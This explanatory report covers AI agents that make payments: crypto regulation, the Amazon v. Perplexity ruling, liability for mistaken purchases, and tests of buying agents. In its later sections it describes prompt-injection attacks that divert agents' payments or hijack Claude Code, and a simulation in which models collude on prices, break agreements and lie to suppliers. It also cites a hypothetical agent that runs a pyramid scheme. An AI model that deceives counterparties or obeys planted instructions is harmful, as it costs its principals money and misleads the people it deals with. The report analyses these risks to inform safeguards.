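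A business that sends money to a self-held wallet must collect details about the sender and the recipient from its own customer, and countries can require more if they consider these transfers risky. In the European Union, if a transfer to or from a self-held wallet exceeds €1,000, a crypto business must verify whether its customer controls the wallet. FATF warned in June 2025 that most illegal activity on blockchains now involves stablecoins, and it has urged countries to assess the risks of payments that bypass regulated businesses.

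This approach makes sense if most money enters and leaves through regulated businesses. It works less well if agents earn stablecoins from other agents and spend them on services, since the money might then circulate for a long time without reaching a business that has to check anyone's identity.

### The argument that cryptocurrency creates new harms

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that this combination creates kinds of harm that ordinary money doesn't. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold tokens and pay them out automatically. The two researchers' July 2025 paper, revised in 2026, identifies four relevant properties of the technology:

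- **Sovereignty.** No bank or government controls the blockchain, so often nobody can halt a payment.
- **Immutability.** Nobody can normally reverse a payment or delete a smart contract.
- **Pseudonymity.** Payments show addresses instead of names.
- **Trustless transactions.** A smart contract pays when its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

Marino and Juels connect these properties to three harms. "Autonomy" means people may be unable to stop a harmful agent or undo what it has done. "Anonymity" means they may not be able to trace the harm to a particular agent, or even tell that an agent caused it. "Automaticity" means guaranteed payment could attract helpers and suppliers, including honest ones who don't know their customer is an agent.

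In the paper's main example, a person tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and it sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Shutting down the agent wouldn't end the scheme, because the contract would stay on the blockchain and could keep taking money from new victims.

The paper's real cases are less dramatic, because the agents didn't hide from anyone or refuse to stop. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 after the attacker secretly gave it a command. Both cases show that irreversible payments make an agent's mistakes expensive, but a spending limit of a few hundred dollars would have prevented most of the loss.

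The paper calls for research into several safeguards. Developers should test whether agents tend to cause harm with cryptocurrency before giving them access to it, and whether other agents can learn to use it on their own. Agents' wallets could have spending limits or also require a person's signature. Some payments could be reversible, and smart contracts could have kill switches. Exchanges and wallet companies could watch for unusual activity by agents, and stablecoin issuers could ask for human approval when a payment looks odd. Marino and Juels want these controls to apply narrowly to agents, since other blockchain users would probably resist them.

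### The case for public ledgers and programmable limits

The opposing case is that a blockchain can make an agent easier to control than a bank account does. A bank sees only its own customers' payments, whereas anyone can see the amount, time and addresses of every payment on a public blockchain. Once investigators connect an address to a person, they can also trace the address's earlier payments.

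The other argument for stablecoins is that spending limits can be programmed. A principal could keep the agent's money in a smart contract that pays at most $80 a day, pays only approved sellers, and requires the principal's signature for anything larger. Misleading the agent wouldn't let an attacker bypass these limits. Gong argues more generally that agents become useful when people can safely delegate more to them, which requires firm limits and records that others can check.

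Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges and issuers have some control, that public records can expose people, and that critics may see only familiar blockchain crimes now committed by agents. They reply that agents differ from human criminals because agents can operate in very large numbers, make mistakes, and pursue goals that nobody gave them.

Each side is mostly right about a different kind of payment. When an agent spends USDC from a hosted wallet with an $80 limit, the owner has capped the spending, the wallet company has a file on the customer, and the issuer can freeze the coins. Of the four properties, only the difficulty of reversal describes this payment well. The four fit much better when an agent controls its own key, holds tokens that no company can freeze, and can publish smart contracts. Programmable limits don't help much in that case, because they protect against an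 agent only if somebody else sets them.

Limits, like mandates, don't account for the combined effect of a series of permitted purchases. According to InfoQ, Cloudflare's controls apply to single payments and not to sequences. Because payment records are public, a seller can usually look up how much money remains at the address that paid it, which could reveal a principal's budget more precisely than a payment token does.

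A blockchain doesn't record what the agent bought, who told it to, or whether the payer was an agent. This matters a lot for attempts to count agents' payments.

### How much agents really pay

By October 2026, agents had made more than 138 million payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, according to a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). This total is cumulative, so it keeps rising even when activity falls. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reported in September that volume on x402 had dropped by 93% during the year.

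*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) warns against treating the number of payments as a measure of adoption. Anyone who benefits from a high count can inflate it almost for free by sending the same cent back and forth between two wallets. The facilitator covers the fee, and nothing on the blockchain shows who controls either wallet, so the transfers would look like real trade.

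The data firm Artemis tries to filter out artificial traffic. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports that Artemis classed about 48% of x402 transactions and 81% of their value as artificial. According to Four Pillars, the artificial share of transactions averaged 64% over the three months to February 7, 2026, and reached 90% on one day. Artemis keeps its exact method secret so that people can't adapt to it, which also makes the figures hard to check. Estimates of the value of x402 transactions over 30 days were $24 million on the protocol's own website, about $3 million from the data firm Allium, and under $2 million from Artemis.

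Some of the remaining traffic wasn't shopping. TRM Labs, which investigates crypto crime, found that speculation dominated the identifiable volume on the Base blockchain in late 2025. Much of it was consistent with people creating memecoins, or joke tokens. In the first half of 2026, most of the volume went through a single payment contract.

In Visa and Artemis data cited in Vaughn's *Visa/Artemis*, the average x402 payment was $0.14 across 109.6 million transactions, which comes to about $15 million in total. Visa's *Agentic Payments* says its figures run to April 21, 2026, and exclude the fake and test activity that Artemis identified.

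Bitquery counted far more, $2.59 billion from 18.3 million payments in August 2026 alone. But 90% of the money moved on one blockchain, Arbitrum, which handled only 1.9% of the payments. Those payments averaged about $6,700, far more than an agent would spend on a price report. Bitquery explains that deposits at trading venues and transfers between blockchains look the same in the data as an agent's purchase. The average payment on Base was about $3.70, but even there the records can't show how many of the buyers were agents.

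## May a seller refuse an agent, and who bears the loss from a bad purchase?

In the United States, a seller can usually refuse agents by blocking them or forbidding them in its terms of service. But in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon probably couldn't use anti-hacking laws against the maker of an agent that runs in the customer's own browser. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the person or business it was buying for normally bears the loss, unless the seller takes the goods back or a payment firm has promised to cover the mistake.

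### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The agent in the case is the Assistant, an optional feature of Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Circuit Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that, before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity launched the Assistant anyway, and Amazon objected again. The dispute centered on the user-agent string, the label that identifies software to websites. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

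Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law against hacking, but it also lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization and obtained information from it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) lists further allegations, including that Perplexity ignored several cease-and-desist notices and sent private account information to its own servers.

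In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the case was close but granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until the case was decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon easily met the $5,000 requirement because its employees had spent many hours developing tools to block Comet. The injunction never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the appeals court then put it on hold.

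That court, the Ninth Circuit, covers nine western states, including California. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to a news report on the investor site Stockopedia. On August 4 the judges threw out the injunction without adopting the key analogy. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on agentic AI and the CFAA.

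### How Comet's design decided the case

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to buy the $60 kettle on Amazon:

1. Comet runs on the customer's computer. It requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant presses the button, and Comet sends the next request to Amazon.

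Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's. The Supreme Court explained in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that "access" means entering a computer system or a part of it. Smith concluded that, on the evidence so far, the customer enters Amazon's system and the Assistant is the customer's tool. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions doesn't count as entering. The Assistant couldn't violate the CFAA either, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word covers people and companies but not software.

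Courts also interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor, even when a company sues under them. If entering accounts with the customers' permission made Perplexity a hacker, the customers might be its accomplices. The judges doubted that Congress meant to make criminals of people who let software shop in their own accounts.

This reasoning is less convincing for the California law, which also covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions on where to click, so Perplexity arguably causes the resulting request. The opinion addresses this in one paragraph and concludes that the customer is still the one who accesses Amazon.

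### Why earlier cases did not settle it

Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that combined a person's contacts from several social networks. During a promotion, it caused messages to go out inside Facebook with its users' permission, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held Power liable. Perplexity's conduct looks similar, but the 2016 court assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers and mostly examined whether it was authorized to, so the decision is little help in determining who accesses a website when a customer uses an agent.

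Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 lower-court decision about a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users. The court found no violation because the extension didn't communicate with Facebook's servers. The Assistant, by contrast, navigates the store and can place orders. Perplexity preferred to compare it to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to do next.

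Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes two other decisions that had already narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't violate the act by using it for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public web pages isn't unauthorized access. A customer who sends an agent into their own Amazon account against Amazon's terms is therefore probably breaking a contract rather than committing a federal crime.

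### What a seller can still do

Smith stressed that the judges were not creating new legal rules for agents. They ruled on a preliminary injunction, so they assessed only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far. Their reading of the CFAA binds federal courts in the nine western states, but courts elsewhere may disagree.

In a footnote to the opinion, the judges note that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Users agreed to those terms, but Perplexity may not have. Amazon could cancel the orders or close the accounts of customers who send agents, but it would lose sales and anger people who like shopping there. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself or had wrongfully led customers to break them. The second claim would be a tort, a civil wrong that doesn't require a contract between the parties,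 and the judges left tort claims open too.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, so Amazon may block any it detects. The ruling also doesn't require agents to identify themselves.

**Agents on a company's own servers.** The judges declined to say what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that let Perplexity itself enter Amazon's servers. The law firm Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability when an agent is more autonomous or communicates more directly with a website (*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

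Meta's assistant Muse, launched in September 2026, could test that last question. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers presumably contact the shop. A court might still treat that machine as the customer's tool, but Meta couldn't use the fact that helped Perplexity most, that the customer's own computer contacted the shop. If courts decide these cases by whose computer contacts the shop, companies will have a legal reason to run agents on their customers' computers, where shops are least able to notice them.

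### The dispute since August

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, according to Kit Yona of the legal website FindLaw. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

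*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the accusation concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint.

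Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before it filed suit, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, by contrast, welcomed Muse. Amazon didn't need a court's permission to block Muse, and for most shops blocking will be cheaper and faster than a lawsuit.

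### Whether shops should have to admit agents

#### Security

An agent signed in to a shopping account can see addresses, past orders and saved payment methods. Comet's screenshots may carry some of this information to Perplexity's servers, and a web page with hidden instructions could trick the agent into misusing it. Amazon may get the complaints when that happens, so it has good reason to want to know when a visitor is an agent.

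Amazon's evidence in court was weak, however. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that it had addressed the risks and that the expert hadn't been able to fully replicate them.

Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that passwords go into secure storage, from which Muse can use them without seeing them. Both statements can be true, because Meta still stores the passwords even if the AI model never sees them. A customer who trusts the model may therefore still worry about a break-in at Meta.

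Security is a better argument for making agents identify themselves than for banning them. A shop that can recognize an agent can hide the customer's old addresses from it, or ask the customer to confirm large orders.

#### Advertising

TechSpot notes that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue. Much of this comes from sellers who pay to appear high in search results, and an agent looking for the best $60 kettle may ignore those paid placements. In *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, Atkins (2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to "bombard" shoppers with ads.

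Amazon told the court that the Assistant might miss the best price, delivery method or recommendation. It has also complained that agents skip the parts of its store that reflect a customer's history. These could be real disadvantages, but Smith found the harm to Amazon rather abstract, partly because customers choose to use the Assistant and may not blame Amazon for its choices. Amazon is entitled to protect its advertising income, but that income gives it a reason to refuse even a safe agent. Its security claims therefore deserve closer scrutiny than those of a shop without ads.

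#### Competition

Amazon launched its own agentic products in 2025, and Perplexity accuses it of excluding rivals. Amazon replies that other intermediaries already need the seller's consent. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said should respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part.

The comparison with a delivery app fits an agent that advertises Amazon's products as part of its own service better than one that works for a single customer in that customer's account. A restaurant may refuse to appear in a delivery app, but few would object if a regular customer sent a friend to collect dinner. Muse and the Assistant partly resemble both the app and the friend, which is perhaps why each company finds its own analogy obvious.

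#### Customer choice

Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*), had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Browser extensions that block ads or read pages aloud to blind users also change how people use websites, often without the website's approval. If a company could make such a tool illegal by sending a letter, it would have a great deal of control over its visitors' computers.

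Sellers can reasonably answer that customers who want to use an agent can shop elsewhere. This argument is stronger for a small kettle shop than for Amazon, whose selection is hard to match. Still, the August ruling is a sensible compromise for now, because it lets a shop refuse agents at its own expense but doesn't let it easily have their makers treated as hackers.

### An agent that buys ten kettles

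Perplexity told the court that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do. This argument helped Perplexity's case, but it could hurt a customer whose agent makes a mistake. Suppose a customer asks an agent for one $60 kettle and the agent orders ten. The shop, which accepts orders from agents, charges $600 and delivers all ten. Nobody has committed fraud, and the shop has filled the order as placed.

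#### Does the order bind the principal?

Under US law, a purchase made by an AI agent is probably a binding contract. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing them. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if no human knew about the order. New York has its own electronic signature law. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies there, protects contracts made by software as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

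In their official comments, the drafters compared an electronic agent to a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. Writing in 1999, they also expected that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. A principal could therefore argue that an AI model that misreads "one" as "ten" isn't a simple tool.

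The argument would probably fail against a shop that had no reason to suspect a mistake. If a human assistant was told to buy one kettle and ordered ten, the principal might still have to pay, because the law often protects a seller who reasonably relied on the assistant's apparent authority. It would be odd if the principal got more protection by sending software instead of a person.

#### When can the principal undo the mistake?

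Section 10 of the same act lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's software, if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly tell the seller about the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms of service.

The right clearly helps someone who types "10" instead of "1" into a shop's form that has no review page. It fits an agent's mistake badly, because no individual made an error while dealing with the shop. The principal could argue that if the agent's order counts as theirs, its error should too. Even then, most online checkouts give the agent a chance to correct the number by showing the quantity and total before the order is final.

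A separate rule applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first can undo an error that the procedure would have caught. The principal would have a much stronger case if the shop had agreed to compare every order with the principal's signed mandate, the mandate allowed one kettle, and the shop skipped the check. A mandate that the shop never agreed to check may still be useful evidence, but it doesn't trigger this rule.

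In other cases, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A one-sided mistake usually makes a contract voidable only if the other side knew or should have known about it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A seller could assume that ten kettles are for an office, but an order for 10,000 from a household account should make any seller suspect a mistake.

It is also hard to say what a seller knew when software made the sale. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered currency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The programs followed fixed rules, so the court looked at what the programmer had known and intended, and it refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. That approach is difficult to apply to an AI model, because its developer can't foresee each purchase as the programmer of fixed rules can.

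The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting addresses this more directly. Under one of its optional provisions, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's software if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew this or should have. This would help a buyer whose agent mistakenly ordered 10,000 kettles, but perhaps not one whose agent ordered ten, because the seller might have no reason to suspect a mistake. The model law has no legal force unless a country adopts it.

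The shop's return policy will usually matter most. If the shop accepts unopened kettles within 30 days, the principal loses only some postage. US federal law gives no general right to return goods bought online. The principal could also try to recover the money by suing the agent's developer, but a lawsuit would cost more than the nine kettles did, and AI companies commonly limit their liability in their terms.

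### Is the payment unauthorized?

Under the Truth in Lending Act, a US cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A cardholder who gives an agent the card has usually given it authority to pay, even if the agent orders too much.

In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent a card to a business associate with instructions not to charge more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 cap on liability for unauthorized use didn't apply, because the cardholder had willingly let the associate use the card. The $500 instruction was a private matter between the two. A principal who tells an agent in a chat window to "spend no more than $80" is in much the same position, unless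 a payment firm enforces the limit.

The rules for debit cards and electronic bank transfers address the problem even more directly. According to official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, a customer who lets someone use their card or code is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker, but a bank would have good reason to apply the same principle to an agent.

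A bank can leave the loss with the customer whether or not software counts as a "person". If the agent is just a tool, the customer made the payment. If the company running the agent made the payment, the customer gave that company access.

If a thief steals the card number from the agent's operator and uses it, the payment is unauthorized because the customer never gave the thief permission. The hardest case is an agent that follows instructions hidden on a web page and sends a thief $600 worth of gift cards. The bureau's commentary treats a payment as unauthorized if someone obtained the customer's card or code through fraud. The bank could object that the thief obtained neither and only misled software that had permission to pay. The rules don't address this directly, and even a careful customer could lose the money if courts side with the banks.

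A credit card customer can also dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, such as when the agent ordered one kettle and the shop sent ten. A dispute doesn't work well if the agent ordered ten, so who pays may depend on a record of the order.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European consumers are in a better position, mainly because they can send most online purchases back. The main rules compare as follows:

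| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning goods bought online | Mostly depends on the shop's policy | Consumers can cancel within 14 days of delivery | Same as the EU |
| Mistakes in an order | An individual can undo their own error if the seller's software gave no chance to correct it | The seller must let consumers find and correct input errors before ordering | Same as the EU, and the customer can generally cancel if the seller didn't |
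| Customer's usual maximum loss from an unauthorized payment | $50 by credit card; $50, $500 or more by debit card, depending on how soon they report it | €50 | £35 |

The right to cancel suits agents' mistakes because the consumer doesn't have to give a reason. If an agent orders ten kettles by mistake, the consumer can return them whether the error came from the consumer, the agent or the shop's confusing website. The consumer usually pays the return postage. Since June 2026, EU shops that sell through a website or app have had to provide an online cancellation function. But the right doesn't cover some purchases, including fresh food, made-to-order goods, and hotel rooms or flights for particular dates. An agent that books the wrong flight can therefore cause a more lasting loss than one that buys too many kettles.

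Under EU law, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank, so a customer who knowingly let an agent pay may struggle to claim that the payment was unauthorized. Giving an agent a banking password could also expose the customer to larger losses, because customers must take reasonable care of their security details and lose the €50 cap on their liability for unauthorized payments if they are grossly negligent. But if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, the customer generally bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. Banks that let agents pay without this check therefore take on some of the risk.

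The EU and the UK also allow refunds for some payments that the customer did authorize. Customers can ask for their money back within eight weeks if the payment went through the seller, as card payments do, they hadn't approved an exact amount, and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. Lawmakers had charges such as hotel and car rental bills in mind. If a customer sent an agent to buy one kettle and was charged €600, the payment might qualify, but banks would probably resist.

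Most of these protections cover only consumers. A company whose agent orders ten servers instead of one generally has to rely on its contract with the seller. Guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority treats a business that uses AI agents to deal with consumers as responsible for what those agents do, much as it is for what its employees do. The guidance covers agents that businesses use, so it doesn't settle who pays when the customer's agent is at fault.

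### American Express's protection for agent errors

Card companies' usual "zero liability" promises cover unauthorized use, so they may not help when an agent had permission to pay but bought the wrong thing. American Express has gone further than the law requires by promising to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered with the company.

The purchase of ten kettles is a good case for such protection, because the principal asked for one and can show it if the instruction was recorded. A vague instruction is harder to judge. If someone asks for "a nice kettle" and dislikes the agent's choice, the agent may not have made an error. American Express also has to guard against customers who change their minds and blame the agent, so it needs reliable evidence of the original instruction.

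Registration helps with this, but it leaves out many of the agents people use, such as one that types an ordinary card number into a shop's website without the card company knowing. It also gives American Express a financial reason to be selective, because the more mistakes a registered agent makes, the more the company may have to pay.

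## How well do agents buy in tests and in daily use?

The cost of American Express's promise will depend on how often agents buy the wrong thing, but neither card companies nor AI companies seem to publish that rate. Tests give a rough idea. Agents are good at finding sellers and placing orders, but they tend to take the first offer they receive and are swayed by where a product appears on the page. Dishonest sellers can also take control of some models through the text they write. For daily use, Meta has reported more than 10 million accounts for its agent Muse and an average purchase of over $200. These figures aren't enough to calculate Muse's sales, because many account holders may never have bought anything.

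### A small shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put an agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, which suppliers to use and what to charge. It could search the web and keep notes. Its customers, Anthropic employees, sent it requests on Slack.

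Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at judging what a purchase was worth. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

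For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An agent that made the same mistake while buying could send its principal's money to a stranger. The payment firm would prevent this by allowing the agent to pay only approved payees.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer trial with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to three cities, and it rarely lost money in a week by the end. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius now had to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price, and its inventory system always showed the purchase price of each item.

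Adding a second agent as a supervisor helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled refunds. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also miscalculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000, reporting $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. Having one agent approve another's purchases is therefore not an independent check when both run on the same model.

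Project Vend tested an agent's judgment as a buyer much more than its ability to pay. In the first phase, the email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a web browser but no way to pay, so it always had to check with a human before buying anything. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven vending machines in offices by that month, and its staff could help with ordering there too, for a fee.

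### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, where every model gets the same task and mistakes lose no real money. In the current version, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* summarizes the test's rules. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It finds suppliers through internet searches and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers ask unreasonable prices or switch the goods after making an attractive offer, and deliveries can arrive late. The agent can't reverse a payment, so it has to spot a bad supplier before paying. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than fit in the model's context window, so the agent depends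 on its notes to remember which suppliers cheated it.

In July 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If the competition began with the usual $500, Opus 5 multiplied its money about 22 times. The result isn't directly comparable with Project Vend, because simulated customers don't spend weeks persuading the seller to give them free tungsten, as the real ones did. Even so, the newer models are plainly far better at running a small business than Sonnet 3.7 was.

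The models, which could email each other under pseudonyms, behaved dishonestly. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Undercutting a price-fixing deal is good for customers, but in the real world the agreement itself would be illegal in the US, and the agent's principal would be responsible for it.

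A spending limit doesn't prevent this kind of behavior, because an agent that deceives a supplier usually spends less. The principal would need to keep the agent's messages and have somebody read at least a sample. A model may behave worse in a simulation because it detects that nobody real will be harmed. That would make the result less alarming, but a principal can't easily find out beforehand whether this is the reason.

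Buying agents can choose badly, be misled by text that a seller or attacker has planted, or exceed what the principal allowed. These failures need different safeguards.

### Choosing badly

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) tested how agents choose between products. They built a mock online shop called ACES, where agents looked at a page and picked a product, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. If an agent buys the same kettle much more often when it is randomly placed at the top of the page than at the bottom, the position must be the reason.

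A product's position strongly affected whether agents chose it. But models from different companies preferred different positions, as did different versions from the same company, so there is no single "top" spot for sellers to compete for. Position still mattered when agents read a plain text list instead of looking at a page. The agents also avoided products marked as sponsored and favored those the platform endorsed, which gives Amazon some reason for its apparent worry about advertising income. Models varied greatly in how strongly they responded to price, ratings and reviews.

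When a person asks for "a kettle", no choice is objectively correct, so an agent's preference for the top row isn't always a mistake. Human shoppers favor it too. The more worrying finding is that agents running on the same model often concentrate their purchases on a few products and ignore the rest. A model update can change which products those are, so a kettle maker could suddenly lose much of its agent business without changing its price or product.

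Sellers can also adapt. When a second AI agent rewrote a product's description to suit shoppers' requests, the product's market share rose significantly in some cases. Sellers have always written descriptions to appeal to buyers, so this isn't an attack, but software can do it for every product and type of request, and can test each version on the same models that customers use.

In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), the sellers are also agents. A customer's agent searches a simulated marketplace, asks businesses' agents about their products, may negotiate, and pays for an offer. The main experiments had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured success mainly by consumer welfare, roughly what the purchases are worth to the customers minus what they pay.

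The best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. Their performance fell sharply as the marketplace grew. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. If real agents behaved like this, businesses would have more reason to spend money on faster replies than on improving what they sell.

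A marketplace could correct for this haste by collecting offers for a minute and presenting them together in random order. A principal could instead require the agent to obtain three offers before buying, much as Anthropic required Claudius to research prices. Ordinary code can enforce either rule, so neither depends on the agent's judgment.

A spending limit protects only loosely against a bad choice, since an agent with an $80 limit can still pay $75 for a kettle sold elsewhere for $60. A mandate to buy one exact product is stricter, but for most household purchases the right to return the goods probably matters more than either.

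These experiments used models from 2025, and the technology has improved a great deal since. Allouah and colleagues already found that newer models did better on simple tasks where one product was clearly the best. But more capable models may keep favoring certain positions, since the group's later tests still found strong position effects.

### Planted instructions

Prompt injection means planting text where an AI model will read it, so that the model follows the text as if it came from the person or company the model acts for. For a shopping agent, the text could be in a product description, a customer review or a message from a seller. The agent has to read such text to shop, and a language model cannot always tell information about a product from an instruction to buy it.

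The Magentic Marketplace experiments tested agents against several kinds of manipulation, including false credentials, invented popularity and injected commands. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the injected commands diverted every payment to the dishonest business. This large difference between models is a problem for shops and banks, which usually can't tell which model a customer's agent is using.

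Newer agents can still be manipulated. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how, in 2026, a researcher took control of Anthropic's coding agent by having it summarize a web page. The agent was running in a mode, the default since mid-August, that lets it choose and use tools without asking. Each step was defensible on its own, but no person had approved the whole sequence. This was one demonstration with a coding agent, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed or how well they would work against a shopping agent. It does suggest that an agent that resisted the attacks in Microsoft's 2025 experiments could still be vulnerable to new ones.

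It is safest to assume, as AP2's designers do, that some attacks will succeed. A low limit on total spending and approval on a screen the agent can't alter both reduce the damage. A payment token restricted to one shop also reduces it, and would have stopped the diverted payments in Microsoft's simulation if each customer had already chosen a business.

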